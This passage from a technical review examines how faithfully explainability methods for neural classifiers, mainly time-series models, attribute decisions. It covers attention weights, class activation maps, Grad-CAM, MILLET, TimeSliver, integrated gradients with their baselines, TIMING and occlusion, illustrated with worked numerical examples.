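Neither was generally true of their bidirectional recurrent networks. On seven binary classification datasets, the average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. The weights were also weakly correlated with the effect of leaving out one word at a time, while gradients and leave-one-out effects agreed better with each other. When an encoder processed each word separately, the correlation between weights and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because the recurrent networks mix information across positions.

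For their main test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. They often found very different weights that met this limit. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. Even shuffling the weights at random often changed the output little. The main exception was patients whom the network classified as diabetic from their hospital notes, where the classification seems to have depended on a few strongly indicative words.

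This test cannot distinguish meaningless weights from redundant evidence. In the earlier example, either of the two abnormal heartbeats was sufficient evidence by itself. Moving the weight from one to the other could leave the score unchanged, and both maps would still point to sufficient evidence. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that several explanations may be plausible, but thought a model should then highlight all of them.

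Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set weights to zero instead of rearranging them. They rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, because otherwise the average state would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. In their hierarchical recurrent networks, removing the single largest weight left the decision unchanged in at least 84 per cent of cases on all four datasets. Redundant evidence could also explain this result.

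Serrano and Smith's main test is more informative because it compares rankings. They removed attention weights from the largest down until the decision changed, then repeated this in the order given by the gradients. For every model with an encoder that mixed words, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. The attention order still did better than a random order in many cases. Decisions changed after far fewer removals when the encoder combined only neighbouring words, and after fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention was about as good a guide as the gradients. They concluded that attention weights are a noisy indicator of importance.

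In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) were convinced by the weak correlations Jain and Wallace reported but objected to their search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and altered them separately for each text, which left a great deal of freedom to find alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to copy the original predictions while using different weights. This also worked, but the weights could not differ as much for the same loss of agreement with the original predictions. They also found that giving every word the same weight hardly reduced accuracy on two news datasets, so they excluded both as tasks that hardly require attention.

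They then tested whether the weights helped a simpler model that processes each word separately. On the diabetes data, this model's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.40 with equal weights, 0.75 with the original network's weights, and 0.50 with weights from a network trained to produce different ones. The pattern was similar for film reviews, but on an anaemia dataset the alternative weights worked as well as the originals.

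This is good evidence that trained weights pick out informative words. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the highlighted words hold class information for another model, but the original network may not have relied on them for a particular decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that the alternative weights should worry anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation. They defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations, so the two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest.

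### Tests on sequences in 2026

Those experiments used text, but three papers from autumn 2026 test attention on measurements or events over time. *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (Akamatsu and Yamanaka, 2026) studies a network that forecasts Panama's electricity demand for the next 24 hours. The network summarises the past week's demand and uses attention to combine the summary with weather and calendar data for each coming hour. A user might assume that the network expects demand to peak in the hour with the largest weight.

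Over 31 days, the forecast peak had a median error of 0 hours. The attention peak, the hour with the largest weight, was off by a median of 5 hours and never matched the actual peak. The weights were not random, however, since the daily profiles had an average correlation of 0.83 with the mean profile, and the profile became almost flat when the researchers replaced the weather data with averages. In three training runs with different random starting points, the attention peak's median error was 4.5, 6 and 1 hours, while the forecast's stayed at 0.

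The obvious interpretation of a profile can therefore be unsupported even when the profile is stable and responds to the input. But the result does not show that the network used weather from different hours than the weights indicate. The weather at noon may affect demand in the evening, and the network uses one set of weights for all 24 forecasts. The network could also have learned the timing of the peak from past demand, since repeating the peak hour from a week earlier had a median error of 0 hours too.

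Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, report a more favourable result for a network that forecasts hospital measurements. Its attention weights apply to channels, such as blood pressure or creatinine, and not to time steps. When the researchers set the three largest weights to zero and rescaled the others, the mean squared error rose by 0.0417 from a usual level of about 0.002. Removing the three smallest weights changed the error by about 0.00001.

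One reason for the good result may be that the network represents each channel separately before a single round of attention, so a weight on creatinine refers only to creatinine. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because removing weights close to zero can hardly change anything, while removing the largest weights can create a very unusual input for the later layers. In one creatinine forecast in the paper, the top three channels held 91 per cent of the weight, so removing them would multiply the remaining weights by eleven. Comparing the attention order with a gradient order, as Serrano and Smith did, would be a harder test.

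*A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (Pandey, Katariya and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of the three to time-series classification. One of its tasks is to predict, from a user's last 100 interactions with short videos, whether the user will watch the latest one for at least 18 seconds. The other is to predict which film a user will choose next.

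The researchers define a faithfulness coefficient, c_f. They rank the time steps by attribution and divide them into 20 groups, from the highest scores to the lowest. They mask one group at a time and record the average predicted probability of the target class. c_f is the correlation between a group's average attribution and the probability that remains after masking it. If groups with average scores of 3, 2 and 1 leave probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, c_f is −1, the best possible value. Reversing the probabilities gives +1, which means the ranking is exactly backwards. These predictions come from a second network with the same design, trained on partly masked sequences so that the masked inputs are not off-distribution.

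The table compares attention tracing, a form of rollout that starts from the last time step, with gradient-weighted attention. SASRec and BERT4Rec are widely used transformer designs for recommendation.

| Network | Videos: tracing | Videos: gradient-weighted | Films: tracing | Films: gradient-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | +0.93 | −0.83 | −0.95 | −0.99 |
| SASRec | +0.38 | −0.95 | −0.03 | −0.90 |
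| BERT4Rec | −0.75 | −0.88 | −0.94 | −0.96 |

On the video task, masking the steps with the most attention hurt the plain transformer's prediction least but hurt BERT4Rec's most. A positive coefficient can arise when the largest weights fall on windows that add nothing, as in the pooling example. The weights may also be large for videos that count against the target class, and masking those would raise that class's probability. Gradient weighting accounts for both effects and reversed the sign for the plain transformer, which fits this explanation, but Pandey and colleagues did not test the cause. The network's design cannot be the only reason, because the plain transformer's coefficient was close to −1 on the film data.

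Gradient weighting was not reliable everywhere either. With 1,000 interactions instead of 100, its coefficient for the plain transformer weakened to −0.31. The researchers attribute this to the softmax, which spreads attention more evenly over long sequences, but SASRec and BERT4Rec still scored below −0.9 at that length. As a correlation, the coefficient also ignores the size of the changes, so a method can score well even if masking hardly affects the prediction. And because a second network makes the predictions, c_f partly depends on whether both networks learned to use the same steps.

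These results are enough reason not to assume that attention weights are a faithful attribution, but they do not show how often the weights mislead users of ordinary time-series classifiers. In the experiments by Schröder and colleagues described earlier, the attention weights of a recurrent classifier were among the explanations that failed when the class depended on a property such as frequency. The weights may also be less informative for smooth measurements than for text, because neighbouring hidden states are then likely to be similar, so a network could move its attention from one time step to the next with little effect on the class score.

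## Class activation maps and models whose window scores add up

Attention weights can mislead because they leave out how much each time step supports a class. Many convolutional networks give every time step the same weight, so the support alone determines the class score. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used this fact to show which parts of a photograph led to a classification (*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, 2015). Wang, Yan and Oates applied the method to time series (*Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*, 2016).

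### Splitting a class score by time step

Let A_m(t) be the output of filter m at step t in the last convolutional layer. Global average pooling averages each filter's output over all T steps, and a linear layer turns the averages into a class score:

f_c = b_c + Σ_m w_{m,c} × (1/T) Σ_t A_m(t)

The weight w_{m,c} does not depend on t, so the two sums can swap places:

f_c = b_c + (1/T) Σ_t M_c(t), where M_c(t) = Σ_m w_{m,c} A_m(t)

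The sequence M_c(t) is the class activation map for class c. Each time step contributes M_c(t)/T to the class score, and these contributions plus the constant b_c add up exactly to that score. Zhou and colleagues set b_c to zero because it hardly affected accuracy.

Suppose a network has four time steps, two filters and no constants. The weights of the two filters are 2 and 1 for "rise", and −1 and 2 for "fall".

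| Step | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Share of "rise" | Share of "fall" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Class score | | | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The network predicts "rise" by 3 to 1. The map for "rise" peaks at step 3, but step 2 does more to put "rise" ahead of "fall". Step 4 adds to "rise" but counts against the prediction because it adds even more to "fall". Explaining why the network chose one class over another therefore requires subtracting one class's map from the other's.

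The choice of class also matters when the network is wrong. *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (2024) applies these maps to recordings of rehabilitation exercises, using the weights of the predicted class. If the network misclassifies a recording, the map shows the evidence for the wrong class.

The shares measure contribution relative to a baseline in which every filter in the last layer outputs zero. There may be no input series that produces this baseline, so it is less natural than it looks.

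Wang and colleagues judged their maps by eye. On CBF, an artificial dataset with three shapes, the maps highlighted a sharp drop for one class, a sharp rise followed by a gentle decline for another, and a long plateau for the third. These results make the maps plausible, but the argument that they are faithful to the model depends on the arithmetic, which is exact only for the last layer.

### What each position can see

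Each position in the last layer depends on a stretch of the input called its receptive field. If the filters move one step at a time and layer i has filters of length k_i, the receptive field covers 1 + Σ(k_i − 1) time steps (Ismail Fawaz, Lucas and colleagues, 2019, *InceptionTime*).

| Network | Calculation | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers with filters of length 8, 5 and 3 | 1 + 7 + 4 + 2 | 14 steps |
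| Residual network with three such blocks | 1 + 3 × 13 | 40 steps |
| InceptionTime, six modules with filters of up to 40 | 1 + 6 × 39 | 235 steps |

In the 30-day stock series, the smallest network's share for day 20 could come entirely from a jump on day 15. One jump can also raise the shares of up to 14 days. With InceptionTime, every position in the middle of the month depends on all 30 days, so all the evidence could appear at a position far from the pattern that produced it. These figures are upper limits, because a trained network may give little weight to the edges of its receptive field.

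A short receptive field makes the shares much more informative. In the earlier example of two abnormal heartbeats, either beat alone was enough for the full class score. The 14-step network cannot compute such a score if the beats are further apart than its receptive field, because no position's receptive field reaches both. Each beat therefore adds its own amount regardless of the other, and deleting a beat changes only the shares of the positions whose receptive fields reach it.

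Some networks also shorten the series, by moving the filters several steps at a time or by pooling, which merges neighbouring values into one. If all three layers of the smallest network moved their filters two steps at a time, the positions in the last layer would be 8 input steps apart. Each would cover 1 + 7 + 2 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 24 input steps, by a formula in *Interpretable time series neural representation for classification purposes* (2023). Stretching the resulting map back to the length of the series makes it look smooth but does not recover the lost detail.

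Zhou and colleagues observed this loss in photographs. When they changed a network's last layer from a grid of 7 × 7 positions to one of 14 × 14, its error in locating objects fell from 49.3 to 43.0 per cent, although its classification error rose from 11.3 to 13.2 per cent. Designers of time-series networks can usually avoid the problem by leaving out pooling. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues note that image networks use pooling mainly to save computation, which matters less when the data have only one dimension.

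A class activation map also merges the channels. The first layer adds up prices and volume within each filter, so the map has one value per day and cannot show whether price or volume was responsible. *dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) tested networks that process each channel separately and produce one map per channel. These networks cannot learn patterns that involve several channels, and the accuracy of a plain convolutional network fell by about 0.05.

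Their own method keeps the channels together but feeds them to a specially built network in 100 random orders. If the map at some time step changes a lot when volume changes position, volume probably matters at that step. The method multiplies the map's variance across positions by the average map. This gives a score for every channel and time step, but the scores no longer add up to the class score.

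### Grad-CAM

Class activation maps require global average pooling followed by one linear layer. *Grad-CAM* (2016) extends them to many other convolutional networks by replacing each filter's weight with the gradient of the class score with respect to the filter's output, averaged over all positions. It multiplies the filter's whole output by this average.

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proves that HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map, up to a constant factor, when the network has the structure that class activation maps require. In other networks, Grad-CAM can give a time step a score with the wrong sign because it averages each filter's weights over time. Suppose a network has one filter with outputs of 1 and 3 at two steps, and the last layer gives these steps separate weights of 3 and −1. The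 steps contribute 3 and −3 to the class score. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1 and gives the steps scores of 1 and 3, so the step that lowers the class score gets the higher score.

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each output by its own gradient before adding up the filters. This gives the correct 3 and −3 and is exact for any network with a single linear layer after the convolutions. With more layers at the end, the gradients again measure only the effect of small changes.

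The usual Grad-CAM display loses more information. It sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1, so the user cannot see evidence against the class or tell whether the strongest evidence was large or tiny.

### MILLET

Class activation maps explain networks that were not designed to be interpretable. *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) introduces MILLET, a framework that instead replaces the pooling step so that the network has to make a prediction at every time step. Multiple instance learning trains a model on labelled collections, called bags, whose members have no labels. In MILLET, the series is the bag and the time steps are its members.

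The version they recommend, conjunctive pooling, has three steps:

- A small network gives each step an attention weight a_t between 0 and 1.
- A linear classifier separately gives each step a score y_{t,c} for every class.
- The class score is the average of the products, f_c = (1/T) Σ_t a_t y_{t,c}.

The products include the support for each class, which attention weights alone leave out. Unlike softmax weights, MILLET's weights need not add up to 1, so a large weight on one step does not automatically reduce the others.

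In one example, a network identified a washing machine from its electricity use. The explanation showed long periods of use just above zero as evidence for a washing machine and short spikes as evidence against it. A map of attention weights could not have made this distinction.

Early and colleagues tested MILLET on 85 UCR datasets with three existing networks. For each explanation, they removed the highest-scoring steps in blocks of 5 per cent until half the series was gone. The deletion score in the table is the average fall in the network's output minus the fall from removing steps in random order, so higher is better.

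| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, MILLET | Deletion score, class activation map | Deletion score, MILLET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer convolutional | 0.828 | 0.838 | 6.53 | 6.50 |
| Residual | 0.843 | 0.845 | 6.45 | 6.01 |
| InceptionTime | 0.853 | 0.856 | 4.14 | 4.76 |

The redesign did not reduce average accuracy, but with conjunctive pooling the explanations beat ordinary class activation maps on only one of the three networks. The paper's main comparison, 6.00 against 5.71, uses the best of four pooling methods for each network.

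The improvement on InceptionTime may not have come from the new pooling. Early and colleagues added MILLET's components one at a time on three datasets. The pooling alone lowered the average deletion score from 1.59 to 1.37, and adding information about each step's position lowered it to 0.84. The score rose to 2.06 when they changed how the network extends the series beyond its ends. Extending it with zeros had created a false signal that led the network to focus on the start and end. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network in training, raised the score to 3.16. An ordinary network might also benefit from dropout and the change to how the series is extended.

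They also created an artificial dataset, WebTraffic, with ten classes. Each series imitates a week of website visits, measured every ten minutes. Nine of the classes contain a planted disturbance, such as spikes, added noise or a sudden cutoff. The best pooling method raised average accuracy from 0.850 to 0.874. Explanations were evaluated by how well their scores ranked the disturbed time steps first, with 1 being perfect. Class activation maps averaged 0.607, the best MILLET versions 0.612, and SHAP 0.266 with 500 samples per explanation. For cutoffs, MILLET mainly highlighted the start and end of the disturbance. This lowers its ranking score but may be faithful to the network, which can recognise a cutoff from its edges.

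### TimeSliver

Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, keep the receptive field short. TimeSliver cuts the series into overlapping segments, usually of 4 to 10 steps, and describes each segment k in two ways. Q_kj is the value of learned feature j, which a convolution computes from that segment. Z_ki is the fraction of the segment's steps at which a channel's value falls into bin i, such as "low" or "high". The model then combines the two tables:

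P = ZᵀQ, which means P_ij = Σ_k Z_ki Q_kj

A linear layer converts P into class scores. With its weights w_ij for one class, the score is:

f_c = Σ_ij w_ij P_ij = Σ_k (Σ_ij w_ij Z_ki Q_kj)

The term in brackets is segment k's exact share. For example, suppose segment A is entirely "low" and has a learned feature of 2, while segment B is half "low" and half "high" and has a feature of 4. Then P is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 for "low" and 0.5 × 4 = 2 for "high". If the weights are −1 for "low" and 3 for "high", the class score is 2. A contributes −2 and B contributes 4.

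TimeSliver's reported scores are slightly different. For each entry of P, the method separates the products Z_ki Q_kj that raise the class score from those that lower it. It divides each product by the largest product across all segments that moves the class score in the same direction, then multiplies the result by the size of the weight. Summing these values over all entries gives each segment a positive and a negative score.

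| | Segment A | Segment B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact share | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Positive score | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Negative score | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Positive minus negative | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The reported scores do not add up to the class score of 2. The paper proves that they do if all the evidence points in one direction and the method skips the division. Skipping the division is enough on its own, because the positive score minus the negative score then equals the exact share. In the paper's tests on four artificial datasets, skipping the division lowered the measure of explanation quality by only 0.03 on two datasets and left it unchanged on the others.

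That measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every planted step ranks above all the others. TimeSliver scored between 0.94 and 0.99. The best competing scores on the four datasets were 0.67, 0.90, 0.76 and 0.96, and Grad-CAM scored between 0.55 and 0.64. TimeSliver's lead was largest where the class depended on the sum of two frequencies planted in different channels.

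On recordings of sleep, animal sounds and engines, the researchers kept only the highest-scoring steps and trained new models on them. With up to 20 per cent of the steps, these models were about 1 to 2 per cent more accurate than those trained on steps chosen by the next-best method. This test shows how much class information the steps contain, but not whether the original model relied on them. In a more direct test on the sleep data, removing the 2 per cent of steps with the most negative scores raised the class score by 0.26, compared with 0.16 for integrated gradients. Removing such steps hardly changed the score on the other two datasets.

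TimeSliver averaged 75.6 per cent accuracy on 26 multivariate datasets, compared with 74.3 per cent for InceptionTime. It was less accurate than a plain convolutional network on some of the datasets used to test explanations, with 72 per cent compared with 78 on sleep stages, and 88 per cent compared with 92 on engine recordings.

### Do these models explain themselves?

Early and colleagues call MILLET "inherently interpretable" because the explanation is part of the prediction. This is true of the final sum, but each step's class score comes from a deep network and may depend on 235 input steps. The sum therefore shows where the network's output contributed to the prediction, which may not be where the evidence was in the input. The description fits TimeSliver better, because values outside a segment cannot affect that segment's exact share. Even so, a user learns which few steps counted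 but not why the learned features responded to them.

Segment scores that add up exactly to the class score do not guarantee a good explanation either. When Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues replaced the bin counts in Z with a transformation of the raw values, the class score was still a sum over segments and accuracy stayed about the same, but agreement with the planted signals fell by 17 per cent on average.

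Comparing TimeSliver with other methods is also hard, because it explains its own decisions, while most of the other methods explained a separate convolutional network. Both models classified the artificial series well, but they may have relied on different parts of the planted signal. TimeSliver could therefore score higher because it uses more of the signal, rather than because its explanations are more faithful.

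For the same reason, neither design can explain a classifier that a hospital or bank already uses. Early and colleagues suggest replacing a trained network's pooling layer and training the network further, but this produces a new model, which may base the same decisions on different features of the data. An ordinary class activation map needs no retraining if the existing network ends in global average pooling and a linear layer.

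## Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradients can explain almost any deep classifier, including recurrent networks and transformers, whereas class activation maps require a convolutional network with a particular last layer. Gradients also give a separate score for every channel at every time step.

### Gradient scores and saturation

The gradient score of a cell is the slope of the class score with respect to that cell's value, ∂f_c/∂X[t, d]. One backward pass computes all 150 slopes for the 30-day stock table. A slope measures how sensitive the class score is to the cell's value, so researchers often multiply it by that value to estimate the cell's contribution. For a linear model, the product is exactly the cell's contribution compared with a baseline of zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*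 that this multiplication always implies a zero baseline, even if the user never chose one.

Both scores fail when the network's output has levelled off, which researchers call saturation. Let x1 and x2 be the strength of two abnormal heartbeats, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and let the class score be f = min(x1 + x2, 1). At (1, 1) the sum is 2, so a small change to either beat leaves the class score at 1. Both gradients are zero, and multiplying them by the input still gives zero, even though the class score would fall to 0 if both beats were absent. Deleting one beat at a time also gives each beat an importance of zero, as with windows A and B earlier.

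Probabilities saturate in the same way when a network is confident. If the predicted class has a probability of 99 per cent, raising its class score by 0.1 adds only about 0.1 percentage points. This is one reason to compute gradients from the class score rather than the probability.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed collecting the gradients on the way from a baseline x' to the actual input x. For input value i, the integrated gradient is:

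IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

As α grows from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual series. The integral is the average slope along this line, and the factor in front is how far value i moves.

In the heartbeat example with a zero baseline, the input at point α is (α, α) and the score is min(2α, 1). The gradient with respect to each beat is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.5. Each beat's value changes by 1 from the baseline to the actual input, so its attribution is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The two attributions add up to 1, the difference between the actual score of 1 and the baseline's score of 0.

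The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x'), a property called completeness. This property can also be used to check the calculation, because software approximates the integral with a limited number of steps. With gradients at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the average slope in the example is 0.4 and the attributions add up to only 0.8, so five steps are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per explanation.

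Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how the method divides it among the inputs. If the path first raised x1 from 0 to 1 and then x2, the first beat would get 1 and the second 0, and the sum would still be correct. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, which is the main argument for using it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of f = min(x1, x2) with a zero baseline and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole score of 1 to x1, while Shapley values give each input 0.5, and they call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey observe that several sets of axioms single out the straight line, but that each set limits in advance which methods are allowed.

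### Windows that look like the baseline

The factor (x_i − x'_i) makes the attribution zero whenever a value equals its baseline, however the network uses that value. Under a zero baseline, a day with zero return therefore always gets zero attribution, even if the network has learned that a flat day after a week of losses signals a recovery.

Suppose a classifier recognises calm markets, and its score for "calm" is 4 − |r1| − |r2|, where r1 and r2 are the percentage returns on two days. In the training data, returns of −1 and +2 are equally common, so the mean return is 0.5. The series to be explained has returns of 0 and 0.5 and a score of 3.5.

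| Baseline | Baseline's score | Attribution of r1 = 0 | Attribution of r2 = 0.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mean return | 3 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Sampled returns, averaged | 1 | +1.5 | +1 | +2.5 |

The flat day is the best evidence of a calm market, but the zero baseline gives it a score of zero because it compares the series with an even calmer one. With the mean baseline, days with an average return score zero instead. Programs commonly subtract the mean from every channel before training, which makes the two baselines identical.

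The last row uses expected gradients, which compute integrated gradients from many real series and average the results. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the attributions then add up to the difference between the input's score and the average score of those baselines. In this example, the flat day gets the largest attribution. But sampling baselines helps only because the classifier responds to the size of a return and not its direction. In a linear model, positive and negative differences from the baselines would cancel, and expected gradients would give the same attributions as the mean baseline.

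The problem is serious in medicine, where a missing signal can be a symptom. For example, a heartbeat that lacks a P wave, the small bump before the main spike, has a nearly flat stretch in its place. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) argue that an all-zero heart trace corresponds to no physiological state, and they use a resting trace as the baseline instead. They first shift the resting trace by up to one heartbeat to match the trace they want to explain. Otherwise, two identical rhythms that start at different moments would differ at every spike, which would produce spurious scores.

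Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, studied pressure recordings of the gullet, in which disease can appear as missing pressure waves. They generated a healthy version of each recording as its baseline. The share of attribution that fell outside the region marked as diseased was 85 per cent with a zero baseline, 83 per cent with sampled baselines and 72 per cent with the better of two ways of generating healthy recordings. The lower share makes the maps more plausible, but the classifier may have used information outside the marked region. Geiger and colleagues did not consider deletion tests reliable enough to determine whether it did.

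No baseline is right for every purpose, so Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking what one wants to measure differences against.

### Problems along the path

With a zero baseline, each point on the path is the whole series multiplied by α. For instance, closing prices of 100, 101 and 103 become 10, 10.1 and 10.3 at α = 0.1. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, ICML 2025) identifies two problems with this. First, the series keeps its shape, so the path does not show how the network responds when only one stretch changes. Second, the training data may not have included such shrunken series, which would make the network's gradients there unreliable.

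The unreliable part of the path can dominate the result. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that gradients in language models were large near the zero baseline, so off-distribution inputs had a disproportionate effect on the integral. It is less clear how often this happens in time-series classifiers, but the concern also applies outside language models. In the three small forecasting models discussed earlier, integrated gradients credited an input because of how the model would behave on input combinations that never occur.

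The inputs along the path can be unrealistic even when the baseline is realistic. For example, the midpoint between two heart traces with different timing has twice as many beats, each at half height.

Gradients can also be noisy. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) reduces the noise by limiting how strongly individual gradients affect the result. On photographs, its attributions were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method when the input changed slightly. However, in tests that add or remove pixels in order of importance, the average improvement was only 0.44 per cent. A stable explanation is easier to use, but stability is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model.

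### TIMING

TIMING, the method that Jang and colleagues propose, keeps parts of the series at their real values while scaling the rest. It has three steps:

1. Choose random segments, each covering consecutive time steps in one channel, and keep their real values. A mask M marks the kept values with 0 and all others with 1.
2. Scale the values marked 1 from zero to their real values, and compute integrated gradients for them.
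3. Repeat this with new masks, and average each value's attribution over the masks that did not keep it.

As a formula, with ⊙ for multiplying matching entries and E for the average over random masks:

MaskingIG_{t,d}(x, M) = x_{t,d} M_{t,d} × ∫₀¹ ∂f(α(M ⊙ x) + (1 − M) ⊙ x)/∂x_{t,d} dα

TIMING_{t,d}(x) = E[MaskingIG_{t,d}(x, M) | M_{t,d} = 1]

Jang and colleagues take f to be the probability of the predicted class.

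The heartbeat example shows what the masks change. The table gives the attribution of x1 at (1, 1) in two networks, assuming the mask keeps x2 half the time.

| | Either beat is enough: min(x1 + x2, 1) | Both beats are needed: x1 × x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 scaled, x2 kept | 0 | 1 |
| Both scaled (ordinary integrated gradients) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TIMING (average) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Sum of TIMING scores for both beats | 0.5 | 1.5 |
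| Actual change in the score | 1 | 1 |

Unlike ordinary integrated gradients, TIMING can distinguish the two networks, because the first row is the effect of deleting x1 while x2 is present. Its scores therefore combine two meanings of importance, contribution and necessity, in proportions that depend on how often the mask keeps the other beat. The segment settings affect these proportions, and so change what a score means.

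The table also shows that TIMING does not preserve completeness, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. They prove that it preserves two other properties of integrated gradients. If the series differs from the baseline in only one value and the output changes, that value gets a non-zero score. Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if their internal calculations differ.

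By default, TIMING keeps 50 segments of 10 to 48 time steps. Jang and colleagues tested these settings on hospital records with 48 hourly steps and 32 channels, where the default segments overlap and cover roughly 60 per cent of the 1,536 values. Results in their cumulative deletion tests varied little with the settings, though limiting segments to 10 steps was slightly worse. These tests do not show which lengths suit much longer series, such as the 600-step motion recordings the researchers also used.

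Computing a full integral for every mask would be slow, so the practical version draws a new mask at each point on a single path. Explaining one hospital record then takes about 0.04 seconds.

### What TIMING leaves unsolved

TIMING still uses a zero baseline for the values it scales. Its formula multiplies by x_{t,d}, so a day with zero return gets a score of zero under every mask. A heart trace that is flat at zero has the same problem.

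The masks can also create new off-distribution inputs. Near the start of the path, a kept segment has its original values while the values next to it are close to zero. Because each segment lies in a single channel, a mask can also keep a day's lowest price unchanged while shrinking the day's highest price below it, which is impossible in a real market.

*Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same research group, presents SWING, a method that explains why a prediction changed between two moments. Instead of a zero baseline, SWING uses the input from one time step earlier, and it follows a path through real past inputs. Its attributions add up to the change in the prediction. Each explanation takes 0.35 seconds.

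SWING requires earlier measurements, which an isolated recording does not have. It also gives a score of zero to values inside a flat stretch, because shifting the stretch by one step leaves them the same. Zero scores are reasonable when explaining a change, but they don't help a doctor understand why the network put a flat trace in a particular class.

### From time steps to windows

These methods score individual values, so a user who wants window scores has to combine them. The choice of rule can reverse the ranking, as in this example with one channel:

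| Window | Daily attributions | Sum | Average | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2 days) | +4, −4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B (6 days) | +0.5 each day | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C (2 days) | +1, +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Window B ranks first by sum, C by average and A by largest absolute value.

The sum is the natural choice for integrated gradients because the window scores still add up to the change in the class score. But positive and negative attributions within a window can cancel. The attributions in A could come from a linear model that compares two neighbouring days. Setting both days to the baseline would leave the class score unchanged, while setting only one would change it by 4. A sum of zero is therefore correct for the window as a whole, even though the model relies heavily on the difference between the days.

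The average corrects for window length and ranks windows of equal length in the same order as the sum. The largest absolute value picks out brief events, but it depends on a single value that may be noisy. It also tends to favour long windows, which have more chances to contain an extreme value.

Another option is to average the absolute values, as *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) does within segments of brain recordings. This rule would give A a score of 4, C a score of 1 and B a score of 0.5. It avoids cancellation but loses the sign. Showing both the sum and the average absolute value would let a user see the direction of a window's contribution and how much cancelled out inside it.

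## Removing windows, and sharing credit with Shapley values

Unlike gradient methods, which need access to a network's internal calculations, occlusion needs only the outputs, so it works with any classifier. It replaces one window of the series with other values, runs the classifier again and records how much the class score falls. Then it slides the window along and repeats. In the 30-day stock series, a five-day window that moves one day at a time has 26 positions, so an explanation takes 26 runs plus one on the original series. Most days lie inside five of these windows, and the average of the five results can serve as the day's score.

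Occlusion measures how necessary a window is. The answer depends on the length of the window and on the replacement values.

### Window length

In the earlier A/B/C example, an abnormal heartbeat in either A or B is enough to raise the class score from 0.5 to 0.9, so removing one window at a time never changes the score. Removing A and B together lowers it by 0.4, while removing B and C together has no effect. If a user averages these results for each window, A gets 0.4, B gets 0.2 and C gets 0. The network treats A and B alike, and A gets a higher average only because it lies at the end of the series, where fewer pairs include it.

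A long window can therefore find redundant evidence that a short one misses, but it locates the evidence less precisely. A short window can also miss a single pattern much longer than the window.

### Replacement values

Most classifiers cannot handle a gap, so the removed window has to be filled with other values. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) describes filling it with zeros, the average value at each time step over a set of reference series, the average over all steps and series, random noise around either average, or the matching stretch of another real series. Two other options are a blur, which replaces each value with the average of its neighbourhood, and a straight line across the gap.

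Suppose a toy classifier detects spikes, and its class score is the largest rise from one step to the next. The series 2, 2, 2, 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 has a score of 3. The table shows what happens when occlusion replaces steps 4 and 5.

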